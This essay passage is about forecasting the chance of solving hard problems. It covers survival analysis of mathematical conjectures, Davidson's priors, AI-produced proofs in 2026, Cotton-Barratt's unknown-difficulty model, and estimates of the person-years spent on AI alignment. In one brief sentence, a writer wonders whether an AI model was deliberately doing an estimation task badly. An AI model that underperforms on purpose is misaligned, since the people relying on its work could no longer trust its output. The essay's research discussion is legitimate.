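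Conjectures that are still open are hard to count fairly. Averaging the solution times of only the solved ones leaves out the slowest cases, while counting every open one as a failure treats a conjecture from last year like one from 1859. AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It counts each open conjecture as unsolved for the years it has been observed, and leaves it out of the calculation after that.

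Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, after 20, 50 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 30 and 80 years. One of the five was solved at age 20, so the estimated share still open at that age is 4/5. The conjecture that is now 30 years old is excluded from the calculation at age 50, because nobody knows whether it will still be open then. One of the remaining three was solved at 50, so the estimated share still open drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent. Only one conjecture is left at age 100, and it was solved then, so the share drops to zero. The estimated median time to a solution is therefore 100 years, whereas the median for the three solved conjectures alone is 50.

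The real curve also reaches zero, at 750 years. Bergal left that last point out of the fit because the spreadsheet function could not accept a zero. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the rest closely, which means that half of the conjectures open at any time should still be open 117 years later:

P(someone solves it within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/117)

On an exponential curve, a conjecture has about a 5.8 percent chance of being solved within ten years, 11 percent within twenty and 26 percent within fifty. If it is still open, its chance of being solved in any single year is about 1 in 170, however old it is.

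These are all chances that anyone in the world solves the problem. If a group supplies a tenth of the effort on a conjecture, and its work is as productive as everyone else's, it should have about a tenth of that chance, or about 0.6 percent over ten years.

The four mathematicians working on the self-rewriting program had a 10 percent chance of a full solution in ten years, nearly twice what this curve gives the whole profession. A forecaster could defend the higher figure by arguing that their problem is easier than a notable conjecture, which may well be true of a new problem that hardly anyone has tried. The four might also supply nearly all the effort, so there would be no need to divide by ten. But the total effort would then probably be much smaller than a notable conjecture receives, and a rate per calendar year does not account for that.

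### Which conjectures people remember

AI Impacts wanted to know about all conjectures but could only collect the ones people remember. Bergal listed several ways this could distort the result, not all in the same direction.

Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if they were solved. A list that lacks the forgotten, unsolved ones has too many successes, which makes the estimated half-life too short and the estimated chance of success too high. People may also be more likely to remember very recent solutions, which would add solved cases to the list without adding open ones. This probably makes the forecast too optimistic regardless of how steadily mathematicians have posed conjectures, though Bergal thought it mattered only because they have probably not done so at a steady rate over the centuries.

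Difficulty can bias the forecast in the opposite direction. A conjecture may become notable because it is hard, while a question that a colleague answers in two weeks seldom gets a name or a Wikipedia article. That would make the half-life too long for an ordinary research problem and the forecast too pessimistic. Bergal also warned that the latter hundred years of data contained few points, which makes the curve less reliable but does not bias it in a known direction.

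A less selective list suggests that the bias towards hard problems is large. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, some famous and some that almost nobody noticed. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began a website that aims to list them all. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site had 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved and about 46 percent were solved. With a half-life of 117 years, solving that share would take about 105 years, and the typical Erdős problem must be much younger than that. The comparison is rough, because AI supplied some of the solutions and the website drew people to forgotten problems. Even so, problems seem to get solved considerably faster when the list includes the obscure ones.

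A forecaster has to judge whether a safety problem is more like a notable conjecture or an average Erdős problem. Specialists may call a safety problem foundational before anyone has seriously tried to solve it, in which case its fame is not evidence that much work has failed to solve it.

The 2020 recheck suggests a better way to measure the rate, which is to count how many of the conjectures still open in 2014 were solved in the next six years. Neither kind of memory bias could affect this count, because the researchers had the list before anyone knew the outcomes. With a half-life of 117 years, we would expect about 3.5 percent to be solved. On a list of 100 open conjectures, that is three or four solutions, so chance alone could easily make the measured rate wrong by a factor of two.

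### Odds for ambitious research goals

Most research goals are less clearly defined than conjectures. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the annual odds of achieving a much broader kind of goal in order to forecast when anyone would build AGI. He asked what chance of success a person should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded.

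A forecaster needs a probability of success for the first year, before there are any failures to learn from. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from past successes and failures, assumes no prior knowledge, so it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within the first ten. Davidson pointed out that this leaves out something widely known, that very ambitious projects rarely succeed right away. He therefore estimated the first-year chance from reference classes.

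He listed several classes, got a limit or an estimate from each, and weighed them by relevance. He acknowledged that he chose his four classes because he could get somewhat meaningful numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant to AGI. The table gives his first-year chances and the ten-year chances that follow from his model. In the version he mostly used, a first-year chance of 1/N gives a chance of n/(N + n − 1) over the first n years.

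| Reference class | First-year odds | Chance within ten years | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.3%; 3%; 17% | Most informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 3% | Weakly informative |
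| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

For ambitious technologies, Davidson listed eleven achievements in fields such as physics, medicine and transport, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He checked his method against the technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. He supposed that ten of these were transformative and expected fewer than one of the ten to arrive in a decade, so a method that gave each of them high odds would predict far more inventions than are likely. His limit for transformative technologies assumed that history contained only two developments on that scale. Setting the limit this way means inferring how soon a technology will be built from how much it would matter, which is much like the reasoning that Yudkowsky accused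 MIRI's sceptics of using.

Davidson settled on a central figure of about 1/300, perhaps higher, and a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, without using a formula to combine the classes. Over ten years this is about 3 percent (range 1 to 9 percent). He called all the arguments behind it fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

The biggest weakness is that all eleven goals on the list were achieved. If for each of them there was another, equally ambitious goal that people still have not reached, the chance of success within 75 years would be about 25 percent, not 50. Davidson tried to correct for this bias in his conservative estimate, but he had to rely on judgement because nobody has a list of the failures. Requiring the goal to be "feasible" makes the bias worse, since success is the best proof that something was feasible.

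The conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but Davidson considered them the least informative about AGI. A safety problem that needs a theorem is more like a conjecture than AGI is, so a forecaster could reasonably weigh the classes differently. The resulting estimate could still be similar, because 1/170 and 1/300 differ by less than a factor of two.

Another objection is that the model treats each year as a fresh try with the same underlying chance of success. Real projects often have to finish one step before starting the next, which makes early success very unlikely. Davidson compared his model with one that had such steps. Their estimates agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades, but the model with steps gave a much lower chance of success in the early years. His figures are therefore probably too high for a group that has just begun a foundational problem, if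 the solution requires a chain of results.

He also conceded that the method responds poorly to small changes in the goal. A slightly easier version of AGI would belong to the same classes and get the same odds. This is a serious limitation for a safety problem, because a solution for a toy program and one for the programs people actually build could both count as an "ambitious goal". The figures also describe whole fields, so an estimate for a small group should use only the group's share of them, as with conjectures.

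### Mathematics since 2025

AI systems have begun to solve open mathematical problems, though some of the early claims were wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions to all ten in published papers. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, explained that he marks a problem as open when he does not know of a solution.

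The mistake also showed that some problems listed as open have already been solved. Counting them as unsolved makes mathematicians' past success rate look too low, and a tool that finds the existing solutions can seem to have solved the problems itself.

The share is harder to state for later results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) described a spectrum from repeating a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as real research, and noted that experts can need time to place a result on it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques, but a few of the problems were famous. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Adamczewski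 and Bloom called this and two other solutions a watershed, because mathematicians had written numerous papers on all three problems without resolving them.

Such announcements do not give a success rate. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody else knows how many problems they tried. One early exception was a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarised. Their system tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that people had by then translated into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It resolved nine statements, or 2.5 percent. These came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom considered only four of them unambiguously resolved.

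The research group Epoch AI then set up a test with a fixed list of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he thought were among the most interesting and difficult on his site. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

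Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts. Those attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, although no successful run cost more than $1,384. If a company published only its successful runs, such solutions would look at least thirty times cheaper than they were.

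The repeated attempts also show that some problems were much more likely to be solved than others. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four, but it failed 172 times on the problems it never solved. This model was nearly certain to solve a few of the problems and probably could not solve most of them at that budget, so the rate of 3 percent per problem should not be read as the chance of solving any particular one.

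These figures were soon out of date. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release. At the rate found in the conjecture study, mathematicians would solve one problem on a list of 68 about every two and a half years.

### OpenAI's October release and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculated in *On mass-produced math* that the company claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6 percent of the problems posed. Based on the conjecture study, one would expect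 the whole profession to solve a similar share in ten years.

A forecaster should count OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts as a large number of probable solutions that nobody has yet verified as a whole. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and it soon revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, and at the end of November more than half of the proofs still lacked a Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

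The denominator of 4,000 is also doubtful. OpenAI did not publish the problems the model failed to solve, though Sutherland thought it should. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. If it did, some of the successes may be answers to questions nobody had tried to answer. But OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved more than 372.

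| Problems tried | Who or what tried them | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems | The system of Tsoukalas and colleagues | 9 | 2.5% |
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures, within $300 each | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3% |
| The same 68, all of Epoch's attempts to September | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7% |
| The same 68, by 29 October 2026 | Anyone | 17 | 25% |
| About 4,000 problems chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's unreleased model | About 234 claimed in full | 6% |

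The best-verified and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It describes where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

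One such success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, because Alpöge's proof would be just as famous if Anthropic had failed on a hundred other problems. But the proof does show that AI isn't limited to solving problems that people had neglected.

### Why the human rate no longer carries over

A rate per calendar year is useful for forecasting only if people will do roughly as much work in a future year as they did in a past one. The half-life of 117 years averages over centuries in which a few people at a time worked on each conjecture. Companies can now run a model on thousands of problems at once. A 5.8 percent chance of a solution within ten years is therefore almost certainly too low for a problem that can be stated exactly and whose solution a computer can check.

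A few months of data can show that the rate of solutions has changed, but not where it will settle. The 17 solutions on Epoch's list would give a new half-life of about seven months, but most of them may have come from one batch, by one model. The problems still open are the ones that model did not solve, so they are probably harder on average, and progress may stall until there is a better model.

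AI models have also widened the gap between the chance that anyone solves a problem and the chance that a particular group does. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that an OpenAI model had twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, as The Decoder reported. A small group can use the same models to improve its chance of finding a proof, but so can everyone else. If a company tries its own unreleased model on every formal problem it can find, a group that once supplied a tenth of the effort may now supply a thousandth. The group's work could then make much less difference, even though the problem is more likely to be solved.

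Foundational problems bring a further complication because other people have to build on the solution. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can still use the theorem because they know it is true. But AI developers who want to adapt a safety method to a new design may need to know why the method works. For them, a correct proof that nobody understands could be progress without being a full solution.

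### Problems without a proof to check

The recent successes depend heavily on easy checking. A model can produce a thousand attempts, and it does not matter if 999 are worthless as long as a computer can find the good one. Without automatic checking, people have to read them all. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, the organisers accepted ordinary written proofs instead of proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers needed a pool of thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. Even then, the submissions were proofs, and trained readers can usually agree in the end about whether a proof is correct.

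A Lean proof also establishes only the exact statement written in Lean. One of the Erdős problems tackled by Tsoukalas and colleagues' system uses the word "density", meaning roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, without specifying which of several definitions applies. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. People also have trouble matching the formal and informal versions of famous problems. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thought that the code did solve the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the solution.

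The answer to the problem of the self-rewriting program can certainly depend on how "goal" is defined, just as the answer to an Erdős problem can depend on how "density" is defined. A model might prove in an afternoon that every new version of the program keeps its goal in some formal sense. Lean could confirm the proof, but it could not show that this formal sense was the one that mattered. Wei Dai had this worry about philosophical problems. The results of 2026 do little to address it, because people had already settled what nearly all of those conjectures meant.

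AI may still help with the uncheckable part, for instance by quickly proving that a proposed definition has absurd consequences, so that people can discard it, but the record of solved conjectures does not measure how much. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chances of solving the two parts separately. In the earlier example, a group had a 50 percent chance of solving the mathematical part of a problem and, if it succeeded, a 10 percent chance of solving the philosophical part. If AI raised the first chance to 95 percent and left the second unchanged, the chance of a full solution would rise from 5 to 9.5 percent. Even certain success on the mathematical part would raise it only to 10 percent.

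## Estimating the odds from the effort already spent

How much a small group's work is likely to add depends partly on how much work has already failed. A rate per calendar year does not show the group's likely contribution.

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, described a way to estimate the odds of solving a problem in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considered problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty nobody can state even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well because it mostly repeats a known task.

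### The model and its derivation

Cotton-Barratt assumed that every problem has a fixed difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it, and that any smaller effort solves none of it. Since nobody knows D in advance, the forecaster has to assign probabilities to a range of possible values.

He proposed a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each doubling within the range. If D lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, it is as likely to be between 100 and 200 as between 500,000 and 1,000,000. The range contains about 13.3 doublings, so each has a probability of about 7.5 percent.

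This shape is easy to calculate with and roughly suits someone who is very unsure. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for being that unsure was that no range from X to 10X should get more than 30 percent of the probability. In this example, each tenfold range gets 25 percent. He acknowledged that nobody's beliefs are perfectly flat with sharp edges, but in the case he drew, the approximation was never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

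Call the lower end of the range x, the upper end y, and the effort spent so far z. On a logarithmic scale the whole range has length ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the part from x to z has length ln(z/x). Belief is spread evenly over that length, so before anyone starts work:

P(solved by the time people have spent z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Now suppose people have spent z and failed. Their failure rules out every difficulty up to z and leaves a range of length ln(y/z). If it reveals nothing else, belief is still spread evenly over what remains. A group that adds d researcher-years will succeed if D lies between z and z + d, which is a stretch of length ln((z + d)/z). Its chance is therefore:

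P(the group succeeds) = ln((z + d)/z) / ln(y/z)

The lower end x no longer appears, because people have already passed it.

A group of twenty people adds 100 researcher-years in five years. If 100 have already been spent, the group doubles the total and has a 7.5 percent chance of success. After 1,000, its chance is ln(1.1)/ln(1,000), or 1.4 percent, and after 10,000 it is 0.2 percent. Past failure makes each further doubling more likely to bring the solution, with the chance rising from 7.5 percent after 100 researcher-years to 15 percent after 10,000. But by then the group's work amounts to only about a seventieth of a doubling.

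The four mathematicians with ten years of funding would add 40 researcher-years. Their 10 percent chance of a full solution is about what the model gives if earlier researchers spent only 20 researcher-years on the problem, with the same upper limit of 1,000,000. If earlier researchers had spent 1,000, the four would have about a 0.6 percent chance. A group's odds are therefore better on a neglected problem, and in this model a problem's importance lowers them only if that importance has already attracted effort.

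The study of mathematical conjectures found that a conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year did not depend on its age. This can be consistent with a model in which the chance falls as failures accumulate, because a field can keep its yearly chance up by growing. If total effort starts at 1,000 researcher-years and rises by 20 percent in the next year, the chance of a solution in that year is ln(1.2)/ln(1,000), or 2.6 percent. With the same percentage growth, the chance would be slightly higher in later years, even though each researcher-year would be less likely to produce a solution.

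### The Pareto version

Cotton-Barratt compared his model with another that Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. It starts from complete ignorance of scale. Someone that ignorant should have beliefs of the same shape whether they measure effort in hours or in centuries, and only a power law has this property. After z units of failed effort, the forecaster's belief about D follows a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values:

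P(the group succeeds) = 1 − (z/(z + d))^α

A small α means a thick tail, so the problem could easily take vastly more effort than people have spent so far. When d is small compared with z, the chance of success per extra unit of effort is about α/z in the Pareto model and 1/(z × ln(y/z)) in the log-uniform model. In both, this chance is roughly inversely proportional to past effort. With an upper limit of 1,000,000 researcher-years, the log-uniform model behaves like a Pareto distribution whose α is 0.11 after 100 researcher-years and 0.22 after 10,000.

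The difficulty is choosing α, which strongly affects the estimate. With α = 1, a group that adds 100 researcher-years after 1,000 has a 9.1 percent chance, more than six times the log-uniform figure. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people might estimate α from a broad class of problems that were eventually solved, but such a class leaves out the failures, as Davidson's list of achieved technologies did. Cotton-Barratt thought most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit for the difficulty than a value of α. That seems right, since people can at least use what they know about the problem to judge whether it could take more than a million researcher-years.

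Davidson's formula for ambitious research goals is the Pareto version with α = 1, measured in years. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to assuming that people had already failed for 299 years. These imaginary years keep the model from giving a new field a large chance of immediate success.

### When the problem may have no solution

One of Cotton-Barratt's readers asked how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he had assumed the goal was possible. If it might not be, he said, the forecaster should multiply the chance of success by the current probability that a solution exists. He thought people would hardly ever need to calculate how past failure changes that probability, because they could use their best current estimate. The calculation is still a useful check, since people may not know how much to adjust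 for past failure.

Suppose a forecaster initially gives a problem a 30 percent chance of being unsolvable. If it is solvable, the first 1,000 researcher-years had a 25 percent chance of solving it, and so a 75 percent chance of failing. If it is unsolvable, they were certain to fail. By Bayes' rule:

P(unsolvable, given failure) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75) = 36%

The problem now has a 64 percent chance of being solvable, which reduces the group's chance from 1.4 to about 0.9 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of past effort. In each case the group adds 100 researcher-years.

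| Researcher-years already spent | Group's chance if the problem is solvable | Probability that it is unsolvable | Group's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 30% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 46% | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 63% | 0.02% |

Failed attempts raise the probability that a problem is unsolvable only slowly, because the problem may just be very hard. Another reader imagined an engineer who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that anyone can design a bridge under harsh constraints, and who expects to lower this to 10 percent after a certain time without success. That drop makes sense only if the engineer would have had a two-thirds chance of finding a design by then, assuming one is possible. Few groups working on a foundational problem could honestly claim such a high chance.

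This result also depends on the lower end of the range. If the problem might have taken only one researcher-year, failure after 1,000 researcher-years is more surprising, and the probability that the problem is unsolvable rises to 46 percent instead of 36.

### How far the assumptions hold

The upper limit y is a guess, but large errors in it change the estimate less than one might expect. The next table shows the same group's chance of solving the problem with 100 researcher-years of work, and ignores the possibility that the problem is unsolvable.

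| Upper limit on difficulty, in researcher-years | Chance after 1,000 spent | Chance after 10,000 spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.1% | – |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 0.43% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 0.22% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.7% | 0.09% |

After 1,000 researcher-years, raising the limit a thousandfold, from one million to one billion, only halves the group's chance. A limit close to the effort already spent can distort the estimate much more. With a limit of 2,000 researcher-years, the model gives the group a chance of almost 14 percent, most of which comes from the choice of limit. Anyone using the model should therefore show the result for at least two limits, one of them far above the limit they think is right.

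The single threshold is a more serious simplification. A reader asked whether technical progress is really all or nothing, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that this was not always a good description. Of the four meanings of success in the earlier table, the threshold fits a full solution much better than it fits progress. Partial results can have value even if nobody ever reaches the threshold, but the model gives them none. The model also ignores luck, since two equally large efforts by different people would always have the same result. Cotton-Barratt believed that allowing for luck would not change the forecast by much, but he left a careful check for a later post.

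He also described cases where the distribution over the range should not be flat. Suppose a problem has a part of unknown difficulty, between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and a routine part that is certain to take 1,000. Nobody can finish in under 1,100, so failure before then is no evidence about the unknown part. The next 100 researcher-years then have a 7.5 percent chance of solving the problem, whereas the simple formula gives about 1.3 percent. This could apply to a safety method that researchers must test on many systems after discovering it.

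In the opposite case, people already know a slow method that is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years and are looking for a shortcut. The probability that the simple model assigns to totals above 100,000 then moves to exactly 100,000, so a group that joins when the total is close to 100,000 is almost certain to solve the problem. Foundational problems by definition have no guaranteed method, so this case is less relevant to them.

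The model also assumes that people know only that they haven't succeeded yet. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this is plainly false for fusion, because nobody thinks spending another $100 today will solve it today. If specialists can tell after 1,000 researcher-years that the answer is at least another 1,000 away, a group that adds 100 has no chance of finishing, whatever probability the formula gives. Its work may still bring the solution closer, which is why Cotton-Barratt thought this error mattered less when choosing what to support.

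A team that has answered nine of ten sub-questions may still be far from done because, as Cotton-Barratt warned, one sub-question can contain essentially all of the difficulty. For the self-rewriting program, that sub-question might be how to define a goal. Nine theorems about programs with a simple, fixed goal would then be weak evidence that the problem was 90 percent solved.

Finally, the model counts all researcher-years equally. A commenter on a post by Woods and Ace on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed that a field's progress is closely related to how many people work in it. This objection applies to past effort as well as to the new group. If only a tenth of the 1,000 researcher-years already spent were relevant to the problem, the right value of z is 100, and a group doing relevant work has a 7.5 percent chance instead of 1.4 percent.

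AI has made effort harder to measure in researcher-years, because nobody knows how many one attempt by a model is worth. It could be almost none on a philosophical question and several on a problem that needs a long search through known techniques. A forecaster who counts only people will underestimate the effort going into problems whose solutions computers can check.

### Person-years spent on alignment

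The model needs an estimate of past effort, which is hard to make for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The most detailed attempt is *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong essay by a writer who calls himself Roger. It starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that places alignment on a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Roger tried to estimate the person-years of effort that each of the middle three represents.

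For the steam engine, he counted only the work of making it safe. For Apollo, he counted the programme and the rocketry that led up to the Moon landings. The figures for these and for P versus NP are rough estimates he got from Anthropic's Claude Opus, and nobody seems to have checked them against historical records.

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
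| Apollo and earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, still open | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI alignment, still open | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

Roger also asked Claude and ChatGPT several times to estimate the effort spent on alignment, using the same counting rules as for steam engines. Their ranges barely overlapped. One of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700, and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000. He found no clear reason for the gap, except that the two models adjusted the published headcount by different amounts, and he wondered whether one of them was deliberately doing the task badly. He then combined the lowest and highest figures, included some theory of how AI models learn, and used 10,000 as a middle value.

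The headcount behind most of these estimates comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It lists 67 active organisations with about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, and counts another 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. McAleese found that the technical workforce had grown by about 21 percent a year. If that rate continued, there would be about 730 technical researchers by autumn 2026.

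McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. He put Google DeepMind's safety team at 30 people, while a commenter thought it had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that McAleese had only ever revised earlier years' figures upwards, and suggested that the current figure was probably too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but that a change in his method had also inflated the figures for the early years. Under a second copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he conceded that he had missed several organisations.

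His figures allow a simple check on the AI estimates. A workforce of 600 that has always grown by 21 percent a year has done about 3,500 person-years of work. If the true count is 50 to 100 percent higher, the total is between 5,000 and 7,000. Roger's middle value of 10,000 is plausible if part-time and academic work adds a few thousand, but 27,000 looks too high.

### What the model gives for alignment

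Suppose alignment could take anything up to 10 million person-years, about three times as much as Apollo. If people have already spent 10,000, a group that adds 100 has a 0.14 percent chance of completing the solution, or about 1 in 700. With Roger's lowest figure for past effort the chance is 0.35 percent, and with his highest it is 0.06 percent. The difference between two AI models' estimates of a historical headcount can therefore change the forecast severalfold.

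The chance for the whole field is much larger. Roger calculated that at 20 percent annual growth, the total work done by the field would reach about two and a half times its current total after five years, which the model translates into a 13 percent chance of success. At 50 percent annual growth, it would reach four times the current total, and the chance would be 20 percent. Accounting for the possibility that alignment is unsolvable would lower all these estimates.

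Roger was fairly optimistic about the problem but more pessimistic about the next five years. He thought the field was about 10 percent of the way to a solution, or perhaps 20 percent not counting routine work. At 20 percent growth, he expected it to reach 25 percent after five years, or perhaps 50 percent not counting routine work and with a lot of help from AI. If the 10,000 person-years so far are 10 to 20 percent of the total, the total is between 50,000 and 100,000. Under the ignorance model, there is only a 10 percent chance that D lies in that range. Accepting Roger's figures therefore lowers the chance of a solution within five years from the ignorance model's 13 percent to almost zero.

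Roger's narrower range comes from a long survey of recent progress. He argued, for example, that researchers no longer have to write human values into a formula by hand, because language models already answer questions about those values well. The simple model leaves out this kind of partial progress, so including it is an improvement in principle. But *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* turns the survey into a percentage using what Roger called a gut feeling, and that percentage largely determines the forecast.

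He also compared alignment with the other two fields at the point when each had taken the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when it was close to finished. Rocketry reached 10,000 around 1950, when von Braun's team in the United States was starting to design a successor to the German V-2. Roger judged alignment less complete than steam-engine safety had been and more complete than rocketry, so he placed its difficulty between theirs.

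The comparison with steam engines depends on what counts as safety work. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years, or about two-thirds. Without them the total is roughly 2,600 to 9,500, and alignment researchers have probably already put in that many. This strengthens Roger's view that alignment is the harder problem. His evidence that it is easier than Apollo is weaker. He noted that stock market investors were betting heavily that companies could build and control AI with human-level abilities, while nothing similar was happening in rocketry in 1954. But investors may be betting mainly that companies can build such AI, and progress on building it can get far ahead of progress on controlling it.

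### Objections to counting person-years

A commenter on the essay objected that a person-year of research achieves more in the 2020s than it did in the 1800s or 1900s, because results spread faster, tools are better, and alignment researchers can run many experiments cheaply. The commenter added that a few people in any field produce a disproportionate share of its important work, and that any such estimate would be very uncertain. Roger accepted these points but replied that his 10 percent figure came mostly from progress in the last five years, so it already reflected modern productivity.

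His reply is a better defense of the 10 percent figure than of the historical comparison. If a modern person-year is worth three from the 1880s, then 10,000 person-years of alignment work are equivalent to 30,000 person-years of work on steam engines, and engineers had made steam engines reasonably safe by that point. Alignment would then be harder relative to steam engines than Roger's dates suggest.

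Counting person-years also leaves out whether people can learn from failure. Early boilers exploded often, and each explosion could teach engineers something. If the first serious failure of a very capable AI is also the last, the same number of person-years would give researchers much less information. People also have to use the solution. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees with Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and had written that he did not expect people to fail if alignment was that easy. The essay argues that he is right only if governments and AI developers start to take the risk of extinction more seriously. Even a correct estimate of D would not settle whether anyone will make the effort in time.

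*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by which techniques would be enough to align a very powerful AI, without using person-years. The levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them, so nobody can calculate a group's chance from the scale alone. But the scale shows, as a total of effort does not, that a strategy that is helpful or even necessary if alignment is easy can be dangerous if alignment is hard. In the hard case, some past work should not count towards z at all, and some future work could make things worse.

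P versus NP shows the same weakness in the opposite way. Roger guessed that it would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about as many as steam-engine safety and far fewer than Apollo, yet Olah's diagram ranks it as harder than Apollo. Roger explained this by saying that few people are able to work on it and that it may need new ideas, which money cannot reliably buy. He doubted that alignment was like this. He expected it to resemble aviation or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions until the risk is low enough, though he could not rule out that alignment also needs a new idea.

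According to Roger, people who do compare alignment with P versus NP tend to believe that most current work will not help with AI far more capable than people, and that the necessary advance lies in an abstract subject that few researchers study. In the model, this neglect improves the odds of a small group that has found the right subject. If only 300 of the 10,000 person-years went into that subject, and the upper limit stays at 10 million, another 100 person-years would have a 2.8 percent chance of success, about twenty times the earlier figure. A group can claim the higher figure only if it has good evidence that its subject is the right one, and supporters of agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), decision theory and the study of human motivation could all claim that theirs is.

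## What a problem's importance says about its difficulty

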